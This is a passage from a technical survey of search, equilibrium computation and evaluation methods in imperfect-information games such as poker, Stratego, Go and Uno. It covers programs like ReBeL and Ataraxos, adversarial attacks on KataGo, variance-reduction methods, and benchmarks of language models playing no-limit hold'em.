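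This sharing takes a lot of computation when a neural network guides the search. Li, Guei and colleagues (2026) explain in *MAPLE* that the network's ranking of moves depends on the sampled deal, so the program has to run the network again at every point on the way down the tree. Their method samples a fixed number of deals before the search and sends them all down the same tree. It drops any deal in which the chosen moves would be illegal, then averages the network's evaluations of the rest.

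The researchers tested this in two board games with hidden stones, comparing MAPLE with a version of AlphaZero that searches each sampled position separately. Both programs faced the same opponents. In Phantom Go on a 9×9 board, MAPLE won 88 per cent of its games and the AlphaZero version won 59 per cent. In Dark Hex on an 11×11 board, MAPLE won 82 per cent and the AlphaZero version won 68 per cent.

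A shared tree does not solve non-locality, because the search still begins at the current decision. A guesser in Coin Toss would ignore the prices at which the first player could have sold.

### Public belief states

A sounder approach is to search from a public belief state instead of an ordinary position. This state combines the public information with the probabilities of each player's possible hidden cards. The program updates these probabilities after each move using Bayes' rule.

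Take a simplified version of Kuhn poker in which everyone knows that Ben holds the queen, while Ann holds the king or the jack with equal probability. Suppose her policy is to bet every time with the king and a third of the time with the jack. If she bets, the probability that she has the king is

(½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓) = ¾.

If she checks instead, she must have the jack.

Let b be the probability of the king after a bet. As in the earlier example, calling wins or loses two chips and folding loses one, so the value to Ben is

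V(b) = max(2 − 4b, −1).

If Ann bet equally often with both cards, b would be ½ and Ben's position would be worth 0. At b = ¾, it is worth −1. Ben sees the same bet in both cases, so only the bet and the probability b together determine the value of his position.

Brown and colleagues explain the idea with an imaginary referee. Two players each receive one of 52 cards, but only the referee may look at them. On each turn, a player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each possible card, and the referee looks at the player's real card and picks a move using the probabilities announced for it. Everyone hears the announcement, so everyone can update the same probabilities for both hands. Neither player has private information any more, but the strategic problem is the same as in the original game. In two-player zero-sum games, each public belief state has a single value,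 as each Go position does.

These states are harder to work with than Go positions because they are much larger. In the referee's game, a state contains 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold. A single "move" consists of 156 probabilities, one for each combination of card and action.

A program must keep probabilities even for its own hand, although it can see its cards. *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) gives the example of a poker player with two kings. If the search covered only deals in which this player has two kings, it would calculate the opponent's replies as if the opponent knew about the kings. The search therefore has to include every hand the player could hold given the public information.

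A search from the public belief state has to cover every combination of the players' hidden information, so the number of cases grows quickly. Brown and colleagues describe a game in which two players each roll one visible die and one hidden die. Each player has to consider only six possibilities for the other's hidden die, but the search covers all 36 combinations of the two hidden dice.

### Safe and unsafe subgame solving

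Poker programs usually begin with a blueprint, a rough policy for the whole game that treats many similar hands as identical. During play, they can recalculate the policy in more detail for the part of the game they have reached, called a subgame. The obvious method is to calculate the current probability of each hidden hand from the blueprint, then find an equilibrium for the rest of the game. Brown and Sandholm call this "unsafe" because it treats those probabilities as fixed, while a real opponent can change their earlier play to exploit the new policy.

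Suppose the blueprint for Coin Toss has the first player play on, as before, three-quarters of the time when the coin lands heads and half the time when it lands tails. The guesser says heads half the time, says tails a quarter of the time and otherwise forfeits a dollar. An unsafe search switches the guesser to the best response from the earlier example, which is always to say heads. That strategy is more exploitable than the blueprint the search was supposed to improve.

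Safe subgame solving gives the first player an extra option at the start of the subgame. They can leave with $0 if the coin is heads or $0.50 if it is tails, which is what they could have won by playing on against the guesser's blueprint policy. If a new policy gave them more than this with either coin, they would do better to stay, and this steers the search away from such policies. The resulting policy is never more exploitable than the blueprint.

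If the guesser stops forfeiting, any probability of saying heads from ½ to ¾ meets both limits. A method called Maxmargin chooses ⅝, which lowers the first player's expected payoff by $0.25 whether the coin is heads or tails. But the equilibrium probability, ¼, is outside the permitted range because the exit payments come from a poor blueprint. If the exit payments had been the equilibrium values of playing on, $0.50 with heads and −$0.50 with tails, only ¼ would have met both limits.

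| Method | Probability of saying heads | Average winnings of the best opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | ½, with some forfeits | $0.50 |
| Unsafe search | 1 | $0.75 |
| Safe search (Maxmargin), payments from the blueprint | ⅝ | $0.375 |
| Safe search, payments from the equilibrium | ¼ | $0 |

A program does not know the equilibrium values in a large game, but it can estimate them well even with a weak policy. In one shortened form of hold'em, Brown and Sandholm computed that the second player should win 37 thousandths of a big blind per hand. A simplified model 0.02 per cent of the game's size gave an estimate of 35 thousandths, although its policies were much easier to exploit than this accuracy would suggest.

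The researchers compared the methods on a larger version of that game, using a blueprint that sorted hands into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 groups. The table gives exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Method | 200 groups | 2,000 groups | 30,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| Unsafe search | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
| Safe search, payments from the blueprint | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |
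| Best version with estimated payments | 49.1 | 37.2 | 8.8 |

Unsafe search did well with the two coarser blueprints but made the best one almost ten times as exploitable. Estimated payments did better throughout, but they give up the strict guarantee because a bad estimate can make the new policy worse than the blueprint.

### Libratus and DeepStack

These techniques were central to Libratus, which in 2017 became the first program to defeat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em. Across its matches against four of them, it won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand. Libratus also used subgame solving to calculate a response when an opponent made a bet that was missing from its blueprint. Older programs treated such a bet as the nearest one in their strategy, which observant opponents could exploit.

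DeepStack, from the same year, searched again at every decision. It looked only a limited distance ahead and used a neural network to estimate the values of the public belief states where the search stopped. Between decisions it stored the probabilities of its own possible hands and the values of the opponent's possible hands, which is all that safe solving needs to continue consistently.

DeepStack's designers trained its network on randomly generated poker situations, including random probabilities for the hands, instead of self-play. They used search to estimate the values of these situations. Brown and colleagues compare this to learning Go from boards with stones scattered at random, because most of the examples would never occur in a real game. DeepStack's designers reduced this problem by using expert knowledge of poker to choose more realistic situations and simplify the network's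 input.

Pluribus, the six-player program, did not use values for public belief states. Where its search stopped, each player could choose among several ready-made policies for the rest of the game. This is the remedy described earlier for rock-paper-scissors with doubled stakes, but it requires strong policies before the search begins.

### ReBeL

ReBeL (2020), by Brown and colleagues, restored AlphaZero's cycle of search and learning. At each public belief state in a self-play game, the program runs CFR on the next few moves and uses its value network to evaluate the states beyond them. The values CFR calculates for the current state become training examples for the network. The program then moves to one of the later states and searches again, repeating this until the game ends. In a perfect-information game, the procedure is close to AlphaZero with a different kind of search.

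Playing against a real opponent raises a further problem, because the program does not know the opponent's policy or, therefore, the true public belief state. In rock-paper-scissors with doubled stakes, suppose CFR approximates the first player's policy as 0.4001 for rock, 0.3999 for paper and 0.2 for scissors. A second player who takes these numbers literally always plays paper, because it is very slightly the best reply. An opponent who expects this can play scissors and win two points every time.

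ReBeL avoids this problem by stopping CFR at a random iteration and assuming that everyone follows the policies from that iteration. Because CFR's policies keep changing, the program may settle on rock in one search and paper in another, but over many random stopping points it plays each move in the equilibrium proportions. An opponent who knows the algorithm still cannot predict where it will stop. Brown and colleagues prove that this approximates an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games if the value network is accurate enough.

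At two-player no-limit hold'em, ReBeL beat the professional Dong Kim by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 69. Kim had done best of the four professionals who played Libratus. Self-play was essential. In a shortened form of hold'em, a network trained on random public belief states learned nothing useful. ReBeL needed a lot of computing power to learn poker, using up to 128 machines with eight graphics processors each to generate its training games.

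### Student of Games and its price in Go

ReBeL was tested only on poker and liar's dice. Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021) trained one algorithm, *Student of Games*, separately on chess, Go, no-limit hold'em and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a mostly hidden fugitive around London.

Its search starts with a small tree and alternates between running CFR on the current tree and simulating play to decide where to add new public states. The tree can therefore grow deep along promising lines, as AlphaZero's does, which matters in games too long to search to a fixed depth. At each new decision, the program uses safe subgame solving to stay consistent with its earlier searches.

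| Game | Result for Student of Games |
|---|---|
| Chess | Rated above the chess program Stockfish 8 running on four threads with one second per search |
| Go | Rated more than 1,100 Elo points above Pachi, an older Go program |
| No-limit hold'em | Beat Slumbot by 7 ± 3 thousandths of a big blind per hand |
| Scotland Yard | Won 55% of games against PimBot, the previous best program |

PimBot, which relies on determinised search, did no better against Student of Games with 10 million simulations per search than with 1 million.

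This generality has drawbacks, which are clearest in Go. Student of Games won only 2 of 400 games against AlphaZero, although the two had similar computing resources for training. Schmid and colleagues estimate that it plays Go like a top amateur or possibly a professional, and they suspect that AlphaZero's tree search is more efficient than CFR when nothing is hidden. Each round of CFR also updates the entire tree, so the total time for these updates grows with the square of the number of rounds.

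*PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) has since applied the same design to competitive Pokémon battles, where both players choose moves simultaneously and each secretly picks four creatures from a team of six. To keep the search manageable, the program assumes that the opponent already knows its hidden choices, so it only has to consider the opponent's possible selections, of which there are at most 15. This assumption makes the program cautious, since it never tries to exploit what the opponent does not know. It won 59 per cent of 150 best-of-three sets against human players online. Most of its strength came from search; the policy network alone lost even to a shallow search with a simple scoring rule.

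### From 1,326 hands to 10³³ arrangements

DeepStack, ReBeL and Student of Games all keep a separate probability for every private situation that the public information allows. That means 1,326 possible hands per player in Texas hold'em, but in Stratego it would mean more than 10³³ arrangements, too many for any computer to list.

This kind of search is also impractical for Uno. After the deal in a two-player game, each player could hold any of about 26 billion seven-card hands. Storing the probabilities of both players' hands for one public belief state would take about 200 gigabytes, and a search visits many such states. Even if identical cards count as the same, each player has more than 200,000 times as many possible hands as in hold'em.

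Kubíček and Lisý try to make the search smaller by learning which private situations are alike. Their program, LAMIR, sorts these situations into a small, fixed number of groups and searches over the groups. In large games, where more than 10¹⁸ states were sometimes consistent with the public information, LAMIR won up to 80 per cent of games against an agent trained with R-NaD. But it handles only games without chance, so it would need to be extended to handle Uno's shuffles and draws.

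Fog of War chess has led to a different solution. Players see only the squares to which their own pieces can move, and they win by capturing the enemy king. A player's information set often contains a million positions, which a computer can store. But a search from public information must also account for common knowledge, meaning what both players know, know that the other knows, and so on. It would have to include every position that a chain of such reasoning connects to the current one, and there can be 10¹⁸ of them. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) gives an example of two positions, reached by quite different moves, that are connected by nine levels of "I think that you think".

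Their program, Obscuro, leaves out most of that chain. It stores every position that fits its own observations and samples at most a few hundred for the search. It adds these samples to the tree from its previous move, but removes any position if it knows that the opponent knows Obscuro has ruled it out. It then alternates between running a fast version of CFR and expanding the tree, using the ordinary chess program Stockfish to evaluate new positions. Leaving out the deeper levels of reasoning is not always safe in theory, because a removed position could affect the right move.

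Obscuro beat the world's top-ranked player by 16 games to 4 and scored 85 per cent over 1,000 games against the previous best program. It ran on consumer hardware. Low-probability moves in an unfinished search may be errors, so Obscuro limits how randomly it plays. It picks from at most three moves, and from more than one only when it rates this as safe. With these limits, it scored 70 per cent against a version of itself without them.

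### Ataraxos

Ataraxos, the Stratego program by Sokota and colleagues, does not use public belief states. It combines networks that choose moves and predict results, a network that predicts the hidden pieces, and a short search before each move.

Self-play trains the first part, with the gradually weakening regularisation described in the section on policy gradients. One network places the 40 pieces one at a time at the start of the game, and another moves them. Both also predict the result. They learn together, since the first network sets up the positions the second plays from, and the results of those games train both.

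The belief network learns afterwards from games between the finished networks. Its input is what one player can see, and its target is the identity of each hidden enemy piece, which the simulator records. It predicts the pieces one by one, using its earlier predictions so that it doesn't give the opponent two flags. The program can then sample plausible arrangements from the network without listing every possible one.

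Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements and simulates what would follow each candidate move. The move network plays both sides for up to 40 moves, and the program averages its predictions of the result. In the match described below, it ran 1,000 simulations per move, which took about 1.3 seconds on one graphics processor.

These simulations look like determinised search, but they avoid strategy fusion because the move network receives only the information available to the player whose turn it is. In the game with Ben's red or blue card, such a network would have to pick a colour without information about which card he holds, so continuing would average 0 and the search would choose to stop.

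Ataraxos uses the average for each move as if it came from training, and makes one further update to its policy, for this decision only, with magnetic mirror descent. The update pulls the policy strongly towards the network's original policy and less strongly towards a fixed reference policy. The program then picks a move at random according to the updated probabilities, rather than simply playing the move with the highest average.

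Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60 per cent and move B 40 per cent, the reference policy rates them equally, and the simulations value A at 0.10 and B at 0.14. With the strengths that Ataraxos used, the update raises the probability of B to about 81 per cent. Without the pull towards the network's policy, B's probability would be practically 100 per cent, even if the difference of 0.04 came from luck in the simulations or a quirk of the move network. Sokota and colleagues measured how much each part of the search matters:

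| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2,095 |
| Full search | 2,218 |
| Search with beliefs that assume a randomly moving opponent | 2,148 |
| Search without the pull towards the reference policy | 2,174 |
| Search without the pull towards the network's policy | 1,733 |

The full search adds 123 points, enough to win about two-thirds of games against the network alone. If the search is not pulled towards the network's policy, the program plays far worse than it would with no search at all. The belief network contributes 70 points, so even crude guesses about the hidden pieces give a useful search. The gain from this method is limited because the program makes only one policy update, however long it searches.

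Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, with four world championships. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for weaknesses and try to exploit them repeatedly. He also received extra money for each win or draw. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

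Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000. It took 16 graphics processors for a week, plus four processors for another four days to train the belief network. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash, DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, cost between $3 million and $4.5 million to train. DeepNash also needed about 5.5 billion games of self-play, compared with 160 million for Ataraxos, so faster hardware and software explain only part of the saving.

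The same design works outside two-player contests. In Hanabi, a cooperative game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, it set new records with two to five players. With three players, it averaged 24.86 points out of 25 and got a perfect score in 90 per cent of games. Results improved with each additional player who used search.

Dou dizhu is closer to Uno, since more than two players compete to empty their hands. Without search, the network beat PerfectDou by 0.152 points a game, the same margin as Fan and Farina's VRPO agent. Search raised the margin to 0.199, and the program with search beat the network alone by 0.107. Dou dizhu has more than 3 × 10²⁴ possible deals, but the search needs only a sample of them. A similar search for Uno could also sample hands instead of listing billions of them, but its simulations would have to sample the cards that players draw during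 the game as well.

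## How to tell whether a learned strategy is good

Ataraxos won 15 of 20 games against a Stratego world champion, which shows how well it plays against that opponent but not how exploitable it is. A policy can win nearly all its games and still have a serious weakness, although people often take a high win rate as a sign of low exploitability.

### Why a single ranking can mislead

A rating system such as Elo gives each player one number and predicts that the player with the higher number will usually win. This works when strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Strength isn't transitive in rock-paper-scissors, where a program that always plays paper beats one that always plays rock, which beats one that always plays scissors, which beats the one that always plays paper.

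Suppose six programs play a rock-paper-scissors tournament. Three always choose rock, one always chooses paper, one always chooses scissors, and one picks among the three moves at random with equal probability. Each program plays every other program, and a tie counts as half a win.

| Program | Average score | Average score if two rock programs switch to scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
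| Always rock | 50% | 70% | 1 |
| Always paper | 70% | 30% | 1 |
| Always scissors | 30% | 50% | 1 |
| Equal mixture | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The program that always plays paper finishes first because the tournament happens to include many rock players. When two of them switch to scissors, the paper program falls to last place without changing its play. The program that chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability never finishes first, although it is the only one that no opponent can beat on average.

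Results against a single strong opponent can also hide how weak a policy is. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained an agent on 100,000 games of Leduc hold'em with A2C, a simple policy-gradient method. The agent lost an average of 0.72 chips a game to a policy very close to equilibrium, but a worst-case opponent would win about 2.4 chips a game from it, roughly as much as from a player who chooses legal moves at random.

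### Calculating exploitability exactly

To calculate a policy's exploitability, a program finds the best response to it. The program can use backward induction, even with hidden information, because the fixed policy and the deck determine in advance how likely each hidden situation is.

Suppose Ann plays Kuhn poker by choosing each of her options half the time. The program goes through Ben's information sets, starting with his last decisions, and at each one picks the move with the highest average payoff over the cards Ann might hold. The table gives his best move and its value in chips.

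| Ben's card | If Ann bets | If Ann checks |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Fold, −1 | Bet, −0.5 |
| Queen | Call, 0 | Bet, +0.5 |
| King | Call, +2 | Bet, +1.5 |

All six cases are equally likely, so Ben wins 5/12 of a chip per hand on average. At equilibrium he would win 1/18 of a chip. The exploitability of Ann's policy is the difference, 13/36 of a chip, or about 0.36.

When Ben holds the queen and Ann bets, the program must choose one reply for him whichever card she holds, because he can't see it. Letting him call against her jack but fold against her king would be an error called strategy fusion, which would raise the value from 0 to 0.5 and overstate Ann's exploitability.

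Finding a best response takes one pass through the game tree, whereas finding an equilibrium with CFR takes hundreds or thousands. Timbers and colleagues report that the best-response calculation takes 30 millionths of a second in Leduc hold'em, while Rudolph and colleagues need 30 to 90 seconds for their five larger games. The calculation is barely feasible for two-player limit hold'em, and no-limit hold'em and Uno are far too large for it.

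The program also has to look up the policy at every information set, which is slow if the agent searches before it moves. At one second per decision, the 27 million information sets of abrupt Dark Hex would take a single computer about ten months.

### Local best response in poker

In a larger game, researchers can look for an opponent that beats the policy, even if it is not the best response. The best response would win at least as much on average. If the players alternate seats so that neither has an advantage, the opponent's average winnings are therefore a lower bound on the policy's exploitability.

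Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, did this with a method called local best response. It keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 hands the program under attack might hold, and updates these by looking up how the program would play each hand. It then picks its own move on a simple assumption: unless the program folds at once, both players will check or call until the end. When there is no earlier bet to match, the value of betting a chips into a pot of P is

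f × P + (1 − f) × [w(P + a) − (1 − w)a],

where f is the probability that the program folds and w is the attacker's chance of winning if it does not. Suppose the pot and the bet are both 100 chips, the program folds 40 per cent of the time, and the attacker wins 45 per cent of the remaining hands. The bet is worth 40 + 0.6 × (90 − 55) = 61 chips. If the attacker would win half of all hands by checking to the end, checking is worth only 50.

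Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. The table gives the attacker's winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Program | Attacker may only fold or call | Attacker's best result when it may also bet |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 3,302 |

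A player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand, less than a quarter of what each of these programs could lose. Yet the programs were among the strongest of their time. Slumbot and Act1 finished second and third in the 2016 competition, where the margin in every match among the top three was less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Act1 lost to Slumbot there, although the attacker won less from Act1 than from Slumbot.

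Much of the weakness came from treating similar hands as identical. The attacker won between 2,597 and 4,040 from these programs using only pot-sized and all-in bets. Nearly all of the programs had prepared for those bets, so unfamiliar bet sizes cannot explain most of the losses.

Local best response can also miss a large weakness. Against the 2013 program, it won only 619 when it could choose from 56 bet sizes in every round, but 5,062 when it had to check or call in the first two rounds. Without that restriction, it bet too early and made the program fold before the pot was large.

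Another program distinguished every hand but had prepared for only a few bet sizes. Limited to those same sizes, local best response lost 536 to this program, although a true best response would have won 90. When local best response could choose from more sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403. A successful attack proves that a policy can be beaten by at least the amount the attacker won, but a failed attack may only show that the attacker was poor.

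### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

Local best response relies on an assumption specific to poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced the method with an exploiter that learns by playing against the fixed policy, using a neural network and tree search as AlphaZero does. In card games, the exploiter samples the hidden cards with the exact probabilities that the policy implies. It avoids strategy fusion by keeping one search tree for all the deals.

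In Leduc hold'em and liar's dice, where the true exploitability could be checked, the exploiter reached between 86 and almost 100 per cent of it. The researchers also compared the exploiter with local best response on three very simple policies for two-player hold'em. The figures are in big blinds, added over both seats.

| Policy | True best response | Trained exploiter | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
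| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Choose at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Local best response assumes that its opponent will call until the end of the hand, which is true of the policy that always calls. Against the random policy, it misses more than a third of the possible winnings. Each result is a lower bound on what can be won against a policy, so researchers can run several attacks on the same policy and keep the highest.

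Timbers and colleagues then attacked their own replica of AlphaZero. In chess, the exploiter beat an early version but failed against all versions with at least twice as much training. The researchers think it failed because it never won a game it could learn from. This failure doesn't show that the replica played soundly, because even the fully trained replica could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5. In Go, the exploiter found an attack that was highly effective no matter how long the replica searched, but the attack depended on how computers score an unfinished board.

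### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

KataGo, a free Go program trained by self-play much as AlphaZero was, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries to beat it. Each adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo, used KataGo's network to predict its replies, and moved on to stronger versions as the adversary improved.

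The first adversary also exploited the scoring rules, by getting KataGo to pass too early. After the researchers blocked that trick, a new adversary found a weakness in KataGo's play. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and this estimate often doesn't reflect the danger until one move before the capture.

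KataGo gets stronger as it searches more positions before each move. At 4,096 positions per move, it is already much stronger than the best human players, but an adversary trained to beat it won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. At 10 million, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

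Human amateurs can beat this adversary, because it plays ordinary Go badly. But the adversary beats KataGo, which beats human professionals. These results form a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors, even though Go has no hidden information. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer.

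KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the self-play games from positions typical of the attack. The original adversary then won almost no games, but with further training it won 47 per cent of its games against the new version.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others on later versions of KataGo. One alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table also includes a result for the December 2023 version of KataGo, taken from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work by the research organisation FAR.AI. In each case the researchers trained an adversary against the defended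 program.

| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
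| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The results come from different adversaries, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Each defended program could beat the attacks it had trained against but lost to new ones. Most of the successful attacks still involved a ring of stones, in variations that human players found no harder to handle than the original. Changing the type of network did not help, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness. An agent that only plays opponents of equal strength may rarely see such positions.

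### What perfect information changes

KataGo's record shows that a high win rate does not prove a policy is sound, even in a game with no hidden information. Perfect information does change which kinds of mistakes a policy can make. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes value mistakes from frequency mistakes. A value mistake is a move that loses value even against an equilibrium opponent. A frequency mistake is playing a move from the equilibrium policy too often or too rarely. Always choosing rock in rock-paper-scissors is purely a frequency mistake, because rock earns the same as any other move against an opponent who plays all three equally often.

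A Go program can make only value mistakes. If several moves secure the best possible result, how often it chooses each one does not matter. KataGo loses rings of stones because it misestimates the value of certain positions, and correct estimates would remove the weakness. More search makes its estimates more accurate, which is why the adversary then wins less often. Better estimates cannot fix a one-move search in rock-paper-scissors with doubled stakes, because its values are already correct and still do not show how often to play each move.

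Mistakes are easier to locate in Go than in games with hidden information. When the Go program KataGo loses from a winning position, the record of the game contains a losing move. A poker player who bluffs too often may not make an identifiable error in any single hand, so an observer needs to see many hands to notice the problem.

Exploitability is less informative in Go and chess than in poker or Uno. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. A worst-case opponent beats both every time, so their exploitability is the same. They suggest also measuring how much training an exploiter needs before it wins. In poker or Uno, even a perfect opponent loses some games to bad cards, so exploitability separates slightly weak policies from very weak ones.

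### How many games are enough

Luck affects every measured win rate. After n games, the standard error of a win rate p is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

which is about 0.5/√n when the players are nearly equal. Suppose an agent wins 54 per cent of its games in two-player Uno. For this result to lie two standard errors above 50 per cent, we need 2 × 0.5/√n = 0.04, so √n = 25 and n = 625. A result of 52 per cent would need 2,500 games, and 51 per cent would need 10,000.

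An experimenter who expects a true win rate of 54 per cent should plan for more than 625 games. With 625, the measured rate would fall below 54 per cent about half the time, which would put it less than two standard errors above 50 per cent. About 1,260 games give an 80 per cent chance of a result at least two standard errors above 50 per cent.

These numbers account only for the luck within games between two finished agents. Another training run with the same method might produce a better or worse agent, and playing more games with the first one would not reveal that.

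Poker needs far larger samples, because a few big pots can outweigh hundreds of small ones. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports a test in which the result of a no-limit hand had a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds. According to Provost and colleagues, a strong professional wins about 5 big blinds per 100 hands. With that standard deviation, it takes about 270,000 hands for such a win rate to be two standard errors above zero. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands against the program Claudico over seven days. They won by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, a huge margin by professional standards, but the result was only of borderline statistical significance.

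### Taking luck out of the results

Duplicate deals remove part of the luck. Two programs play each deal twice and swap seats in between, so each of them gets the good cards once. If c is the correlation between one program's two results and σ² is the variance of each, the variance of their average is

σ²(1 + c)/2.

An agent that gets the better cards in one game gets the worse cards in the other, so c is usually negative and the average varies less than it would over two unrelated deals. The gain can be modest. When Lisý and Bowling combined duplicate deals with averaging over the hands a player might have held, their margins of error shrank by about 20 per cent, equivalent to playing 56 per cent more hands. In Uno, the two games can also diverge quickly, because once a player draws at a different moment, the next cards in the pile go to different people.

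AIVAT, the method that gives the paper by Burch and colleagues its name, estimates how lucky each event was and subtracts that luck from the result. Suppose Ann has to draw a card in Uno. A quarter of the possible cards would give her position a value of 0.5, and the rest would give it −0.1, so the average before the draw is 0.05. If she draws one of the good cards, the method subtracts 0.45 from her final result. If she draws one of the others, it adds 0.15. The average correction is

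¼ × (−0.45) + ¾ × 0.15 = 0.

The corrections average to zero even if the estimated values are wrong, because the method calculates the average from the same estimates. Poor estimates only make the method remove less of the luck. Q-boosting uses the same principle to reduce noise during training.

AIVAT corrects for an agent's random choices in the same way, provided the evaluators know its policy. An opponent cannot see the agent's cards, so it would have responded to the same bets in the same way whatever the agent held. AIVAT can therefore use one hand of poker to average the results over all the private cards with which the agent might have made those bets, weighted by how likely each is.

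In no-limit hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation from about 26 chips per hand to 8, so the same precision took about a tenth as many hands. Correcting only for the cards reduced the standard deviation to 21. In Leduc hold'em, with almost perfect value estimates, AIVAT removed 99.8 per cent of the standard deviation. Provost and colleagues also report a tenfold reduction in the number of hands needed with their own implementation, although *PokerSkill* (2026), which uses the same testing service, reports a reduction of about thirtyfold.

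Such corrections can reverse the apparent result of a match. Pluribus lost chips overall in its experiment with five human professionals at the table, but the corrected results showed that it had outplayed them.

The evaluators must choose the value estimates before they see the games. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, showed what can otherwise go wrong, using 10,000 hands from the Pluribus experiment. When they adjusted the estimates to make the corrected results vary as little as possible, all 14 players appeared to have won more than 2 big blinds per hand, which is impossible in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. With other adjustments, they could get extremely statistically significant results both that a player had won and that the same player had lost. The original analysis of Pluribus did not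 have this fault.

Giving less weight to hands with uncertain value estimates reduced the number of hands needed by up to 43 per cent, but it can introduce a bias that ordinary AIVAT does not have.

### Winning more from weak opponents

Equilibrium play gives up more against a weak opponent in some games than in others. Against the A2C agent in Leduc hold'em, the near-equilibrium policy won 30 per cent of what a best response would have won. In liar's dice, the figure was 87 per cent.

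An agent that adapts to its opponent's habits can win more, but it has to accept some risk. The rock-paper-scissors player from earlier chooses rock half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each. An agent that chooses paper with probability w and otherwise mixes all three moves equally gains an average of w/4 points a game against this player, but it would lose an average of w points a game to an opponent who always chose scissors. At w = 0.2, the agent gains 0.05 points a game and risks losing 0.2. Against a player who always chooses rock, the same strategy would gain 0.2, so the risk is more attractive when the opponent's habit is stronger and less likely to change.

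In most card games, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, equilibrium play gains an advantage because opponents make value mistakes as well as frequency mistakes. Provost and colleagues consider value mistakes hard to avoid in poker without a good understanding of the game. Rudolph and colleagues observe that in complex games, strategies with low exploitability tend to win reliably in practice, even when their exploitability is not zero.

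The right measure depends on whom the agent will play. If an Uno agent will only meet the same three programs, its win rate against them is a sufficient measure. If people can study the agent and look for weaknesses, its exploitability matters more. With three or more players, researchers can still calculate how much each player could gain by changing only their own policy, and Fan and Farina define exploitability as the average of these gains. But zero exploitability no longer guarantees any player a particular result, because two opponents can change their policies at once.

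### Language models at poker

Provost and colleagues, who work for the poker-training company GTO Wizard, tested language models on two-player no-limit hold'em in March 2026. The models received a text description of each hand and could not use calculators or other tools. Each played 5,000 hands against the company's program, which approximates equilibrium play. The table shows some of the AIVAT-corrected results, in big blinds per 100 hands.

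| Player | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 (reasoning effort: extra high) | −16 ± 3 |
| GPT-5.4 (reasoning effort: extra high) | −17.8 ± 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 ± 4.5 |
| Always fold | −64.6 ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 25.6 |
| Random moves | −284.9 ± 30 |

The best models lost far less than a player who always folds, while GPT-4, released in 2023, lost about twice as much as that player. The gaps between the top three are too small to rank them. AI companies have since released stronger models, so these scores do not represent the state of the art.

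Some of the losses came from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 was wrong about its own cards in around 2 per cent of cases, for example by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit, and the error then affected the rest of the hand.

The company's program does not adapt to its opponents, so the test penalises value mistakes but not frequency mistakes. Provost and colleagues found signs of frequency mistakes. In one common situation, GPT-5.3 raised only with its very best hands and called with almost all the others it played, so an observant opponent could fold whenever it raised. The models also randomised much less than the company's program. Their losses are therefore only lower bounds on their exploitability, which Provost and colleagues expect to be high.

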